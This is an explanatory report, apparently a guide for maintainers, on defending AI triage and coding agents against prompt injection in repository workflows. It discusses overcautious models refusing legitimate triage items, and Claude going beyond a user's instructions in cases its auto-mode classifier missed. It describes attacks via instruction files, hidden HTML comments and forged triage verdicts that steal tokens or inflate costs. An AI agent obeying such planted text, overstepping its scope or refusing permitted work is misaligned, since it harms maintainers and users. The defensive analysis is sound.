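| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
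| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in issues and pull request descriptions, but seven obeyed the attacks in both instruction files. The wording seems to have mattered little. When the researchers tried ten paraphrases of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of them worked from the instruction file and none from the description.

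Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 didn't follow the instructions in either file. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's documentation uses in an example, may do even better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed the instructions in both files, so a project shouldn't count on its next model to solve the problem.

The instruction-file attacks also worked in all five runs when the researchers tried them on GitLab and on a Hugging Face agent. Stealing a token through the description also worked every time on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that this agent gives a description as much authority as an instruction file, but did not confirm it.

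#### Could a stranger do this under the default settings?

The Claude and Codex results need some care to interpret, because the default settings should have kept strangers out. Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` so that runs on outsiders' pull requests would receive the project's secrets, but they report leaving the Claude and Codex reviewers on `pull_request`. Anthropic's documentation says that on a public repository, a reviewer triggered by `pull_request` runs only on pull requests from within the repository. Both actions also require write access.

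These results therefore seem to show what happens once a hostile branch reaches a running agent. They don't establish that any stranger could get one there unless the project relaxed a default or a maintainer started the run. Tenable's finding shows that a maintainer could realistically start such a run.

Anthropic has also closed part of this route. According to *fix* (mahangu, 2026), a proposed change to the Claude action, by April the action already restored the main `CLAUDE.md` from the trusted branch. It did not restore `CLAUDE.md` files in subfolders, which Claude also loads. The proposed change would restore those too.

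Anthropic advises projects to put the trusted branch in the main working folder and the outsider's files in a separate one. This is sound advice, but if Claude loads instruction files from subfolders, the project should also delete any that came with the outsider's files. A list of filenames to delete will need regular updates. Isbarov and colleagues note that agents have begun to load custom commands and tools from other kinds of file, though they did not test whether those could be used for an attack.

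### What an author filter stops, and what it costs

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five harmless review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 | Harmless tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Stop the checkout step from saving the token | 6 | 5 |
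| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 | 4 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Saved token, tools and Markdown defences together | 2 | 4 |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

Every project that uses the checkout step should stop it from saving the token. This takes one line (`persist-credentials: false`) and caused no problems in the tests. Restricting tools stopped the thefts that needed a shell, but it could not stop a reviewing agent from following instructions in a file to overlook a flaw.

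None of the nine attacks tested got past the author filter, because they all came from accounts outside the trusted list, which the filter refuses. It would not have stopped a hostile instruction file that somebody had already merged. If the filter checks only who started the run, it would also fail when a maintainer starts the agent on a stranger's branch. Human approval of each run has the same limit.

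The figure of four tasks out of five depends on the choice of tasks in the same way, and it probably understates how much many projects would lose. An author filter prevents the agent from reviewing any outsiders' contributions. If outsiders send 80% of a project's pull requests, the project loses 80% of its automatic reviews. Maintainers are likely to have wanted the most help with those pull requests, since they know least about their authors.

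Only the author filter stopped the attack that tried to run up the project's bill. The attacker submitted a pull request with a description of the maximum length and asked for a very long answer. This cost the project $1.11 each time the model complied and $0.32 each time it refused, so a hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111. A content filter or a more resistant model can't recover money the project has already spent on starting the agent.

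The filter seems well worth its drawbacks for a coding agent, which can change the project's code. Outsiders rarely need to start one, and a maintainer can still write tasks for it based on their reports. The converter's maintainer should check the permission of whoever starts the run, and separately limit the agent to text from people she trusts. The same rule would make her triage agent useless, because its job is to read reports from strangers.

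## Using an AI to sort public reports without giving it authority

The converter's triage agent needs a different kind of protection. The maintainer can assume that a hostile report will sometimes take control of the model, and make sure the model can do little harm when that happens. The usual method is to quarantine the model, so that it only picks answers from a short list and ordinary software handles every other step.

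### The quarantined design

For the converter, sorting one report could work like this:

1. A program fetches one new report, removes any HTML comments and sends the rest to a model in a fresh session. The program keeps the key for the model service, so the model can't leak it.
2. The model reads the report. It has no tools, no secrets and no way to write to the repository.
3. The model fills in a form by choosing one permitted value for each field.
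4. Another program checks the form. If a value is missing or isn't on the list, the program discards the whole answer and leaves the report for the maintainer.
5. A separate job, which has a token for writing to issues, applies the labels that match the permitted values. It takes the issue number from GitHub's event and never from the model's answer.

The form might have four fields.

| Field | Permitted values |
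|---|---|
| Kind | Bug, feature request, question, documentation, spam, unsure |
| Area | Reading files, converting, saving, installing, unsure |
| Severity | Crash or lost data, other, unsure |
| Possible duplicate | None, or one of ten open issues that an ordinary search found |

A stranger who completely controlled the model could choose among 990 combinations of these values (6 × 5 × 3 × 11). They couldn't run a command, change the labels on someone else's report or write a sentence for another agent to read.

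This protection depends on leaving out free text. A summary field would be convenient for the maintainer, but a coding agent that later read the summary might follow a stranger's instructions in it. If she wants summaries, she should keep them where only people read them.

The duplicate field needs extra care because the model has to read old issues to fill it in. Someone could plant instructions in one issue that make the model mark every later report as a duplicate of it, so the program should only suggest duplicates and never close a report as one.

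### Where the design comes from

The idea of a quarantined model goes back to Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposes splitting an assistant into two language models and an ordinary software controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, has no tools, and could "go rogue at any moment".

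As in FIDES, the privileged model gets only variable names for untrusted text. To summarise an email, for example, it requests a summary of variable 1, which holds the email, and then instructs the controller to display variable 2, which holds the summary. It never receives the text of the email or the summary.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and safely pass it on. Triage fits this exception well, and it doesn't need the privileged model, since a short program can turn an answer such as "bug" into a label.

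Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build and one mistake could leak untrusted text to the privileged model. These problems are serious for a general assistant but much less so for a triage form with four fields. He later welcomed CaMeL as addressing a flaw in his pattern.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, put the general rule more strictly. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees, and the converter's form combines two of them:

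- In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results. The converter's list of labels works this way.
- In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model session reads each untrusted document, and a later step combines the answers. If that step uses no language model, or accepts only answers in a form too narrow to hold instructions, one hostile document can't affect how the system handles the others.

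Triaging fifty issues in separate agent sessions, as in the map-reduce pattern, is safer than giving them all to one agent at once. In a shared session, one hostile issue could cause the agent to mark the other 49 as spam.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also considered a coding agent that needs information from untrusted documentation. In their safest design, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted description, for example with method names limited to 30 characters. They think instructions in the documentation are unlikely to survive the conversion, but the coding agent doesn't get any of the explanations or examples.

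The same method could extract a version number or an operating system from a bug report. It works poorly for the steps to reproduce a crash, because users describe those steps in their own words.

### A false answer can pass every check

A program can check that "bug" is a permitted value, but not that the report describes a bug. A stranger who influences the model can therefore get it to mark a worthless report as an urgent crash, and the answer will pass every check.

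Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this weakness. In their example, a model checks each file for an invoice, and an attacker can write a file that the model wrongly marks as one. They point out that the attacker could have got the same result by supplying an actual invoice. Similarly, someone who wants the maintainer's attention can write a convincing bug report.

This argument holds only if a label affects the order in which the maintainer reads reports and doesn't also give a coding agent permission to start work. A convincing bug report shouldn't be enough to start an agent, so a false "bug" label shouldn't be either.

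Attackers have already tried to forge such permission. The fake review note in Microsoft's `agent-framework` repository, from July 2026, called for the exact values that the project's gate checked for. A fixed vocabulary would not have stopped this, because the attacker wanted one of the permitted answers. Nakibly and Babo point out that the triage agent then lets in the text it was supposed to keep out.

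In August, three issues in `Azure/azure-sdk-for-js` contained fake triage instructions that told the agent to change the labels on a different pull request and conceal the change. The quarantined design would block this because the job that applies labels gets the issue number from GitHub. An agent that can choose which item to label doesn't have this protection.

A pull request to Google's `adk-python` contained both kinds of request. Its text included instructions for the triage agent to post a comment saying a bot had verified the pull request, then label it as documentation. A quarantined model couldn't post the comment, but it could still return "documentation" as the label.

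Nakibly and Babo classify eight attacks in their census as attempts to forge a verdict, all addressed to triage agents. Seven named the agent's real tools or output fields, so a public project should assume that attackers know its list of permitted values. The census doesn't establish whether the live agents obeyed. Nakibly and Babo recommend that a model's verdict alone should never open a security gate.

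### Replaying the attacks on five models

To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed offline all 43 from their census. They gave each model a short prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, along with tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were mocks that only recorded what the model tried to do.

The researchers ran every item twice on each model, once with the hidden text and once without it, for 430 runs in total. A response counted as following the attack only if the model followed the instructions in the hidden text and didn't do the same thing without them. Another model judged the responses first, and the researchers checked every one that it marked as following the attack.

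| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer after the hidden text was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed eight of the 43 attacks, seven fully and one partly. The other four models followed none. Seven of the eight attacks Luna followed were on triage agents. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict, including the fake instructions from the Azure repository, and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets.

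The quarantined design would have stopped those four thefts, because the model would have had no secrets and no tools for sending them out. It would not necessarily have stopped the forged verdicts. A triage agent has to be able to choose labels, so those attacks would still succeed whenever the attacker asked for a label on the permitted list.

This matters because projects tend to choose small models for triage. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a workflow that uses GPT-5 mini to label issues in GitHub's Agentic Workflows repository several times a day. GitHub chose the model because it is fast and cheap, and because telling a bug report from a documentation report doesn't require a larger one. That seems right for honest reports. But Luna's results suggest that a project that saves money on triage could end up with a model that is easier to fool, although Luna and GPT-5 mini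 are different models.

#### When the model refuses

A larger model can block legitimate triage along with the attack. Opus gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet gave none to 16. Opus still refused six items after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text.

When an answer is missing, the converter's program should send the report to the maintainer. If the program treated a missing answer as "nothing to do", she wouldn't see the report. Processing each report separately also helps, because one hostile issue could otherwise stop the model from sorting a whole batch.

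#### What the replay can and can't tell a project

Each model gave only one response per item, so the researchers judged multi-step attacks by their first step alone. They also wrote their own prompts, and a real project's prompt could make its agent safer or more vulnerable. Zero successful attacks in 43 attempts is encouraging, but if we treat the attacks as a random sample, a model with a true failure rate of up to about 7% could plausibly produce that result.

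The attackers in this test also couldn't adapt. An attacker who keeps rewording a report might do better than these results suggest, as the adaptive attacks did in Ma and colleagues' tests.

Removing HTML comments ended compliance completely, but this was almost guaranteed because the census contained only attacks hidden in those comments. The test therefore provides no evidence about instructions in a visible title or description.

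Removing the hidden comments is still worthwhile for a triage agent, because it is easy and the agent then reads much the same text as the maintainer. But removing them from everyone's posts would also delete the notes that some projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's own members and bots.

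### GitHub's version: safe outputs

The safe outputs feature of GitHub Agentic Workflows provides much of the quarantined design. The agent has no write permission, so it requests an action in a structured format, such as adding the label "bug" to an issue, and a separate job checks the request and carries it out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that its developers wanted agents to have no access to secrets from the beginning.

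The checks cover the format of a request, the number of requests and whether the project allows the action, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*. Before that job runs, GitHub also scans the agent's output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. The scan is useful, but it would probably have difficulty recognising a forged verdict, since a false "bug" label looks exactly like a true one.

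GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists sensible defaults for labelling. The agent can label only the item that started the run, which would block an attack like the one in the Azure repository. GitHub also rejects labels that don't already exist, and limits the agent to five requests with up to ten labels each.

But the agent can choose any existing label unless the project restricts it. A project can list permitted labels under `allowed` and forbidden ones under `blocked`, and GitHub checks the forbidden list first. GitHub suggests blocking labels by pattern, such as all those that start with "~", which projects often use to start workflows. Blocking by pattern is useful in a repository with hundreds of labels, but a short `allowed` list is safer for most triage agents because a maintainer who adds a new trigger label may forget to block it.

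Safe outputs also let a triage agent post comments and write reasons for its choices, which the quarantined design does not allow, so a project has to decide who or what will read that text. A workflow that configures no outputs can still create one issue per run, because GitHub turns that on automatically.

### How a sorting agent can reopen the route

Suppose the converter's coding agent starts whenever an issue gets the label `agent-ready`, whoever applies it. If the triage agent can apply that label, a stranger can start the coding agent by fooling the triage agent, even though the project appears to have a promotion step.

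Labels are only one of the ways this can happen with safe outputs.

| Permission given to the triage agent | How it can give work to a coding agent | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Add labels | The label starts the coding agent | List permitted labels and leave out any that start a run |
| Assign an issue to an agent | Copilot starts work on the stranger's issue | Leave this output out |
| Create an agent session | Copilot starts work from text that the triage agent wrote | Leave this output out |
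| Start another workflow | The triage agent chooses the inputs for a more powerful agent | Leave this output out, or require a person's approval |
| Create issues | The new issue appears under a bot that the coding agent may trust | Don't accept tasks from the triage agent's account |
| Post comments | The comment may mention a coding agent by name | Set `max-bot-mentions` to 0 |

By default, GitHub disables mentions such as "@copilot" in an agent's output only after the first ten. A project can lower this limit, but the comment setting for this is easy to miss. Whether a mention starts a coding agent depends on which accounts that agent accepts, but a triage agent has no need to mention one.

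GitHub also lets a project require a label (`copilot-ready` in its example) before the triage agent can assign an issue to Copilot. GitHub checks for the label just before the assignment. This works only if the label is restricted to maintainers, because a triage agent that can apply the label can meet the condition itself.

If a project needs a triage agent to start another workflow, it can require a named reviewer to approve that step first. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* recommends doing this through an environment, a repository setting that can require approval before a job continues.

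Maintainers also need to be careful when they rerun a failed job. GitHub lets someone with admin or maintain access replay the outputs of an earlier run, including outputs that its scan blocked. This helps after a false alarm, but the maintainer should first check why the scan blocked those outputs.

### Can a model's confidence justify skipping review?

On 23 July 2026, GitHub released a preview of three controls for agents that sort issues. An agent gives a reason for each change and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the rest for a person to accept or decline.

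The controls cover labels, fields, issue types, closing issues and assignees. In Agentic Workflows, they also cover assigning an issue to a coding agent. If a project has enabled that output, a coding agent could start work on a report that nobody has reviewed because the triage agent rated its own decision highly.

According to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, a repository can choose one of four levels:

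- "Full control" holds every change for review.
- "Cautious", the default, applies only high-confidence changes.
- "Balanced" applies routine, clear-cut changes and holds anything ambiguous.
- "Full automation" applies everything except changes that the agent flags as uncertain.

In August 2026, GitHub offered Copilot's own automations only in private and internal repositories. Agents can also use the controls through Agentic Workflows or GitHub's programming interfaces, so a public project would presumably need one of those.

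GitHub calls approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can change them without suggesting the change first, so GitHub tells projects to control agents through permissions instead. Safe outputs help because the agent has no write permission of its own, but the agent still supplies the confidence rating that determines whether its request needs review.

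An attacker who can get a model to return "bug" can presumably also get it to return a rating of "high". The same model produces the rating after reading the same text, so the rating isn't an independent check. In 2023, Willison considered a related idea, a system that would learn which actions were less risky and approve them automatically. The idea made him very nervous because attackers look for the unusual cases that such a system would get wrong.

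Confidence may still be useful for honest reports, but a project should measure how often high-confidence changes are correct before relying on it. GitHub's announcement and documentation give no figures for this. In the run GitHub described from its own triage workflow, the agent labelled two issues with high confidence, but other automation had written both, so the run provides very little evidence about how the agent would handle a confused user's crash report.

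The converter's maintainer could test her agent in staged mode, which shows the changes it would make without applying them. If she compared 100 of its high-confidence labels with her own and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. She would also learn nothing about how the agent handles attacks unless she included some in the test.

She can let the sorting agent apply labels for kind and area automatically, because an error rate of 3% is fine for labels she can correct in a few seconds. She can use the agent's confidence ratings to decide which labels to check first. She should review any decision to close a report, because a user whose crash report is closed by mistake may not come back to argue. The sorting agent should not have permission to start the coding agent, however high it rates its confidence.

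## Running the public intake so that reports get answered

Even with a good sorting agent, the converter's maintainer has to read reports, reproduce crashes and decide what to do about them. If she falls behind, users stop getting replies, and eventually somebody suggests letting the coding agent deal with the backlog. That suggestion is much easier to turn down if people are keeping up with the public channel.

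### What makes an intake monitored

A monitored intake needs five things, and none of them requires AI:

- A named owner reads the channel, and a named deputy covers holidays. When four people share an inbox, each can easily assume that another has replied.
- An acknowledgement time tells users when to expect a first reply, say within two working days. This reply doesn't have to settle anything. curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, had a bug bounty that paid for confirmed vulnerabilities. Its team typically answered the first 477 reports in under an hour but needed about 36 hours to confirm a real vulnerability.
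- A separate private route takes security reports.
- Every report gets a visible outcome, such as accepted, declined, duplicate or waiting for information, with a sentence of explanation. If the maintainer writes a separate task for the agent, she can link to it from the user's report. She shouldn't link the other way, because the agent might follow the link.
- An alarm goes off when the oldest unanswered report passes a certain age, and it reaches someone other than the owner. Age is a better measure than the number of unread reports, since ten from this morning are less worrying than one from last month. A seven-day alarm would have flagged the warning that Cline left unanswered about a month before the researcher published it.

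The security route is private so that attackers can't read about a flaw before users have a fix, but anyone can still write to it. A security report therefore deserves no more trust than a public issue. It may be more dangerous to an agent, because it often includes a program that demonstrates the flaw. Whoever runs that program should use an isolated machine without the project's credentials.

A project should also test its security route before announcing it. curl left HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports, but returned about a month later, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The team had found that GitHub's private reporting emailed confidential reports in full and offered no way to publish invalid ones.

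### How a queue falls behind

Suppose one person can handle 50 reports a day. If reports arrive at random, the average time from a report's arrival to its completion is 1/(50 − arrivals per day) working days. The table assumes an eight-hour day.

| Reports arriving per day | Average time to completion | Average number of unfinished reports |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 day (24 minutes) | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.1 day (48 minutes) | 4 |
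| 46 | 0.25 day (2 hours) | 11.5 |
| 48 | 0.5 day (4 hours) | 24 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |
| 50 or more | No stable average | Keeps growing |

Going from 40 to 48 reports a day adds 20% to the work but makes the average wait five times as long. At 48, the person can answer only two extra reports a day, so the backlog from a busy morning can take days to clear. The backlog grows without limit even at exactly 50 a day, because idle time in a quiet hour can't be used to answer reports that arrive in a busy one.

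This is the standard formula for a queue with a single server. It assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one-fiftieth of a day, and that one person handles reports one at a time. The result is a long-run average, so a particular week could be much better or worse.

A flood of generated reports can therefore overwhelm human triage even if none of them contains planted instructions. If the project gets 30 genuine reports a day, 20 generated ones a day are enough to make the backlog grow indefinitely. With 30 generated ones, the backlog grows by ten reports a day, and after four working weeks a new report has about four days of work ahead of it.

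Plausible reports do even more damage because they take longer to disprove. If each generated report takes twice as long as a genuine one, ten a day will saturate the same person, even though she would receive only 40 reports a day, which looks comfortable in the table.

Reports also come in bursts, which the formula leaves out. curl got 18 security reports within 24 hours in May 2026, as its lead developer wrote in Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Two years earlier, it took two months to get that many. In 2025, a report to curl typically occupied three or four people for at least half an hour each. At that rate, 18 reports would take at least 27 person-hours.

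### Why a backlog leads to an agent

Overloaded maintainers have good reason to want an agent's help. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Connecting the coding agent to the tracker looks like an easy fix because every report then gets an immediate response.

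But this mostly moves the queue from triage to code review. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* describes how Ghostty's lead developer gives new issues to an AI agent for a first pass most mornings. The agent's hit rate is around 10 to 20%, which works for him because he starts the agent himself and can ignore the failures. If an agent with the same hit rate opened a pull request for each of 48 daily reports, someone would have to review and reject about 40 of them.

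An agent that only sorts reports can shorten the wait considerably without this problem. If it meant the maintainer didn't have to handle eight of those 48 reports, such as obvious spam, the average wait would fall from four hours to 48 minutes.

### What curl tried

curl has probably documented its flood better than any other project. Its bug bounty ran from 2019 until the end of January 2026, when, as Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, recount, AI-generated reports had made triage unsustainable. In one of the last weeks, described in Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne and the team confirmed none of them.

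By then the team had tried several milder measures. LWN reports that Stenberg added a field to the submission form requiring reporters to declare any use of AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used it. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat.

Ending the payments seemed to work at first. Reports had become less frequent by Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, though he warned that it was too early to tell and that poor AI reports had already reached the new inbox. By Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate.

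However, these later reports were much better. The 2026 figures in the table come from ETN's *Avoimen koodin kehittäjillä uusi ongelma*, a Finnish trade article based on Stenberg's account.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | About seven a month | 15% |
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Under 5% |
| 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |

At these rates, curl would confirm fewer than nine vulnerabilities from a year of reports like 2025's and about 55 from a year like 2026's. Roughly another third of the 2026 reports described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Practically all the recent reports involved AI, so a rule that rejected AI-written reports would now reject most of the useful ones. Better filtering can't fix this kind of overload, because the team still has to repair the flaws.

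It isn't clear how much the money mattered. Better AI models alone could explain the rise in quality after the bounty ended. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, but their numbers stayed flat while curl's rose. Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) reports that the developer Jeff Geerling has the same trouble with pull requests, though he pays no bounties.

Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors use AI to make their GitHub accounts look impressive to employers. A project can't remove that incentive by changing its own rules.

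#### A month without security reports

In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports. The project announced the dates in advance (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026), kept its ordinary issue tracker open and promised normal service to customers with paid support contracts. It also delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog.

This clearly worked for the maintainers. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes almost immediate relief and time to review features that had been waiting. curl issues its own CVE identifiers, which obliges it to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such emergency came up.

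Seven reports arrived in the first week of August, and one was confirmed as a low-severity flaw, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. The team had expected a rush, but seven reports a week is about the usual rate for 2026.

We don't know how much the break harmed users. Someone emailed a vulnerability report to Stenberg's private address in July, and he ignored it. Even a serious flaw would have had to wait unless a paying customer reported it. A later curl release fixed a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the user's machine, so people do report such flaws. An announced break is still better than an inbox that looks open but that nobody reads, because the reporter knows to try again or contact someone else.

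#### Moving minor flaws into the open

People who report a flaw privately can't check whether somebody else has already reported it, and AI has made this problem worse. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security. The Linux project responded by directing such reports away from the private list.

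curl did something similar on 26 October 2026. It now asks people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues, and keeps only the more serious ones private. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help assess and fix them, and accept that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly earlier. It is too soon to say whether this reduces their workload.

In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers filed the reports as issues over several days to soften the effect on the team, which is a sensible way to handle any large batch. They confirmed five of the vulnerabilities and judged another 36 reports to be ordinary bugs.

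A project that copies this policy should first check whether its agents start work on new issues. Its public tracker will contain more reports from strangers that include working demonstration code, and those agents may run that code.

### Limits on who can submit

GitHub has given maintainers more ways to limit submissions in 2026. In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open, as Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reports. Later that month, GitHub (2026) let projects limit issue creation to people with write access.

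The last setting is useful for a discussion-first tracker because it makes GitHub enforce the written rule that only maintainers open issues. The public can still start discussions if the project leaves them open, and the setting doesn't restrict comments on existing issues. If the project has no other open channel, the setting blocks useful reports from the public along with unwanted ones.

A limit on open pull requests per contributor seems fairer than a ban, because it restricts someone who uses AI to send thirty without affecting a newcomer with one fix. A determined person may still get around it by using several accounts, which is also why curl's bans failed.

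Vouching puts more weight on personal trust. *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (Rudra, 2026) describes a tool that lets other projects adopt a vouching rule like Ghostty's, but it was written at the tool's launch, too early for results. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and only 39% said they were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement, compared with 73% for stricter automatic tests.

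Structured forms can help if they require something the maintainer can check. Help Net Security reports that GitHub's security team now requires a working demonstration of each flaw. This should catch more false claims than asking people whether they used AI. It will do less to reduce the number of valid reports, because AI has also made demonstrations much easier to write.

### What stricter entry costs

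Afroz and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how widespread the flood is. They compared 2025 activity in 294 popular GitHub projects with a forecast based on the previous two years. Pull requests were 6.8% above the forecast, about 520 extra a week.

That is fewer than two per project. Regular contributors sent almost all of them, and people who contributed only once sent about 25 a week across all 294 projects. Issues were 8% below the forecast, but the researchers treat this result cautiously because issue activity was already changing before 2025. They also couldn't see who had used AI. So although curl was overwhelmed by submissions from strangers, the average project in 2025 wasn't.

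Small increases in reports still matter when a project is near its limit. In the earlier example, a 6.8% increase from 46 reports a day would raise the average wait from two hours to more than a day. The same increase would barely change the wait at a project that gets 20 reports a day.

The clearest change was in how often projects accepted pull requests from one-time contributors. The acceptance rate was 18% below forecast, a fall from about half to about two-fifths. This supports maintainers' complaints about quality, but a project that refused all one-time contributors would also turn away the two-fifths of pull requests it would have accepted.

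Afroz and colleagues worry most about the long-term effect. Maintainers usually start with small contributions, so a project that shuts out newcomers could look healthy for years while it runs out of future maintainers. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that the most common countermeasures were closing pull requests, blocking users and disallowing autonomous agents, and concluded that the effect of these measures on legitimate contributors was still unclear. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) leaves the same question to future research.

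Some evidence suggests that floods of reports drive away experts too. Shubham Shah, a respected security researcher, described much longer waits for reviews of legitimate reports, and said he couldn't see himself continuing to send good research to programmes that treat him like someone with no track record. An open intake that is overloaded can therefore lose good reporters, just as a strict one can.

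A project that tightens its rules for submitting reports will find it hard to see what it has lost, because its average response time covers only the reports that get in. Suppose the converter receives 48 reports a day, half of them genuine, and a strict form stops 12 worthless reports and six genuine ones. The average wait falls from four hours to 24 minutes, but that average excludes the six users who gave up.

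The converter's maintainer can reduce this loss by requiring only the version and a description of what went wrong, since a first-time reporter may not know how to supply more. She can ask for a sample file after she has replied. She should also leave one simple route open, such as a discussion category, and read a random sample of the reports her rules rejected each month. If she keeps finding real crashes among them, the rules are too strict.

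## Human approval and what passes into the queue

With a well-run intake, the converter's maintainer gets a handful of reports each week that deserve work. To move one into the coding agent's queue, she has to decide whether the project wants the work done and what text the agent will receive. If she assigns the user's issue directly to the agent, she makes both decisions with one click, and she may have thought about only the first.

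Isbarov and colleagues treat human approval separately from the defences they tested because it makes an automatic service wait for a person. GitHub can hold a workflow run from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it, which prevents an attack from starting before then. Once given, approval neither restricts the agent nor removes malicious instructions from the text, so any attack the maintainer fails to recognise can still reach the agent.

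### Promoting a report step by step

The maintainer can improve those odds by following the same procedure for every report.

1. **Read the raw text.** She can see hidden HTML comments by opening the description for editing. Some characters are invisible even there. Isbarov and colleagues cite an attack on instruction files that used zero-width characters and text-direction marks to get past human reviewers. A short program can flag these.
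2. **Reproduce the problem.** She should do this on an isolated machine if the report includes code or files. The most useful result is a test that fails now and will pass once somebody fixes the bug. For a feature request, she can confirm what the user is unable to do today.
3. **Decide whether the project wants the change.** Many reports contain both a problem and a proposed solution, and she can accept the problem while rejecting the solution.
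4. **Write the task.** It should state what must change, what must stay the same, which files are concerned and how to tell that the work is finished.
5. **Attach outside material as labelled evidence.** If the agent needs part of a log, she can copy the relevant lines into a separate file and mark them as coming from an outsider. The label doesn't stop a model from following instructions in those lines, so she should attach only what she has read.
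6. **Record the approval.** The record should show who approved the task, when, and exactly which version of the text.

A clear scope also helps any software that checks the agent's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that compares Claude's actions with what the user asked for. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history.

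### A reasonable request with a bad fix

Suppose the converter's web version lets people share a converted file through a private link. Each link ends in a random 32-character code made up of digits and letters from a to f. A user reports that emailed links often fail because some email programs add a full stop or cut off the end. The user suggests checking only the first eight characters, since those are enough to tell the links apart.

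The bug is real and the argument is nearly right. With 10,000 shared files, the chance that any two codes start with the same eight characters is only about 1%. But keeping strangers out is much harder than telling links apart. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so someone guessing at random would open one of the 10,000 files about once every 430,000 attempts. At 100 attempts a second, that takes a little over an hour.

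#### Approving the report in place

The maintainer reads the raw text and finds nothing hidden. She adds a full stop to a link, sees it fail, and assigns the issue. The agent implements the user's suggestion and adds a test with a damaged link, and the test passes.

She now has to notice the problem when she reviews the code, and she may not. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an agent's work. They tested the code and looked at its output, but didn't gather the evidence needed to find a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. For the converter, the missing evidence would be a link with the wrong ending, which should fail but now opens the file.

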